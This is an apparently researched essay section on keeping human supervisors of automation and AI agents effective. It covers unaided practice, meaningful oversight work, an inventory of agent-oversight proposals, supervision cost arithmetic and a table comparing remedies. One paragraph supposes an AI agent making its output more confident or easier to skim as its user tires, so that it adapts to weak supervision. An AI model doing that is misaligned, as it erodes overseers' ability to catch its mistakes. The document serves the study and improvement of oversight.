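Some practice without AI may not be enough to maintain doctors' performance. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did almost half of the examinations without AI after the clinics introduced it. If the drop in detection came from a loss of skill or care, and not from a change in patients or working conditions, that much practice did not prevent it.

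Unaided practice means doing some work more slowly. Employers can limit the lost time by choosing tasks that teach the most, such as unfamiliar cases with a known answer. Checking against the known answer also gives people feedback, which they may not get from ordinary unaided work.

### Making supervision a job worth doing

A supervisor can have enough time, information and skill but not care enough to use them. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science supervised an AI system that graded students' tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the work and designed a better screen for it.

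Many people supervising the AI began by checking every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or to make sure borderline cases were fair. They wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and how the AI reached its decisions. They also wanted to contribute something of their own and to discuss difficult cases with colleagues and with the AI.

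Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with an established theory of job design to produce a list of twelve points for designers to consider. According to the theory, good work is stimulating, lets people master something, gives them some control, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

The workshops are useful evidence of what makes this work unpleasant, but they did not test whether people catch more errors when the job is more satisfying. The two aims can conflict. For example, some participants liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would leave errors in the others. Checking by risk seems more promising because it gives people a problem to solve and directs them to the work that needs attention.

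### A list of proposals for AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi collect many of these ideas in an inventory for AI agent developers and organisations that use agents. They present the inventory as proposals and did not test it. The table adds the most relevant evidence from work with agents.

| Type of proposal | Examples | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate obstacles | Deciding first; questions before approval; confirming a risky step | Ordinary approval requests stopped few dangerous commands; no known test of the other forms |
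| Better use of attention | Limits on what an agent may do; grouped review; automatic checks | Automatic checks did well in Anthropic's test |
| Measuring supervision | Review time; rate of disagreement; planted errors; audits | Planted errors revealed poor supervision; no known test of whether they improve it |
| Training | Work without AI; practice in judging output; noticing one's own fatigue | People improved after feedback in one small experiment |
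| Scheduling | Breaks; rotation; shifts | No known test |
| Design of the role | Suitable expertise; separate supervisors; rewards for careful work | No known test |

Two of the measurements are the researchers' own ideas. One tracks whether a user asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired, which might mean the agent is adapting to weak supervision.

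Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of measurement is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. It may also stop working once people know about it, because a reviewer whose manager counts minutes can leave a page open while doing something else. Measuring how many planted errors people catch is harder to cheat, because the easiest way to score well is to find errors.

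Unlike most other remedies, the proposals for the supervisor's role address the user's own interest in approving the work. Mitchell and colleagues would have the work checked by someone who does not benefit from approval, and would remove targets that reward volume, like those of the Robodebt staff. However, a separate supervisor needs time to understand the task and may know less about what the user wanted. Using one is easier to justify for a payment system than for an office memo.

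They argue that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits have an advantage because they do not rely on a tired supervisor to notice that something is wrong. But an audit depends on the auditor's judgement, so it moves part of the burden to another person.

### When no supervisor could do the job

Some supervisory jobs may not be fixable. The first of Cabrall and colleagues' six approaches is to avoid them. A carmaker, for example, would skip the stage at which the car drives and a person must watch it. The person would either drive or have no duty to supervise.

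Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about fast industrial failures. If a process can fail within seconds and without warning, an operator has no time to work out what is happening, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so its crew needs enough practice to keep it stable while they think.

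A little arithmetic shows why adding a supervisor cannot rescue an unsafe system. Suppose automation saves b minutes on each job and fails with probability p, at a cost of L minutes. Without supervision, it is worthwhile if b > p·L. A supervisor who catches a share h of the failures in time to prevent the loss, and spends c minutes on each job, changes the condition to

b > (1 − h)·p·L + c.

If the supervisor can catch only 5% of failures, 95% of the expected loss remains, and the employer has to pay for the supervision as well. An organisation that relied on such a supervisor might also introduce a system it would otherwise have rejected.

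Supervision can be worth keeping even when it is imperfect. Catching half the failures may be well worth the time if each one is serious, and a partly automated system can be safer than a person working alone even when that person is a poor supervisor. Changing the system can also make some supervision jobs feasible. For example, having a coding agent work on a copy of a database gives its user time to find mistakes that might do immediate damage in the live one. Supervision is useful if a competent person, with the time and information actually available, would catch enough failures to make a difference. It is often possible to test this by planting errors before the system goes into use.

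### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short periods of manual control | Neglect of a machine that usually works | Moderate; one direct experiment | Switching, and slower work |
| Breaks | Falling attention | Strong in laboratories, limited in workplaces | Extra staff and handovers |
| Rotation | Falling attention | Weak; a similar task helped little | Handovers |
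| Planted errors | Reluctance to report rare faults; lack of feedback | Good for measurement, limited for improvement | False alarms and possible loss of trust |
| Clearer displays | Loss of situation awareness | Moderate | Design work, and more to look at |
| Grouped or delayed requests | Interruptions | Moderate for timing, weak for AI agents | Delays, and errors that spread |
| Checking by risk | Too much work to check | Strong in breast screening, uncertain elsewhere | Sorting, and errors in sorting |
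| Random samples | Unknown or changing error rate | Strong for estimating errors, weak for stopping them | Time spent on sound work |
| Automatic checks | Too much work to check; missed errors | Strong for errors they can recognise | Upkeep and false reassurance |
| Deciding first | Automation bias | Limited; no known test with AI agents | Repeating part of the task |
| Practice without automation | Loss of skill | Weak; few long-term tests | Slower work |
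| More meaningful work | Low motivation | Weak; workshops only | Redesigning the job |
| A separate supervisor | Wanting the work approved | Weak; mainly reasoning | Another person's time |
| Full automation or none | A supervisory job nobody can do | Depends on the task; mainly reasoning | Unsupervised failures, or no automation |
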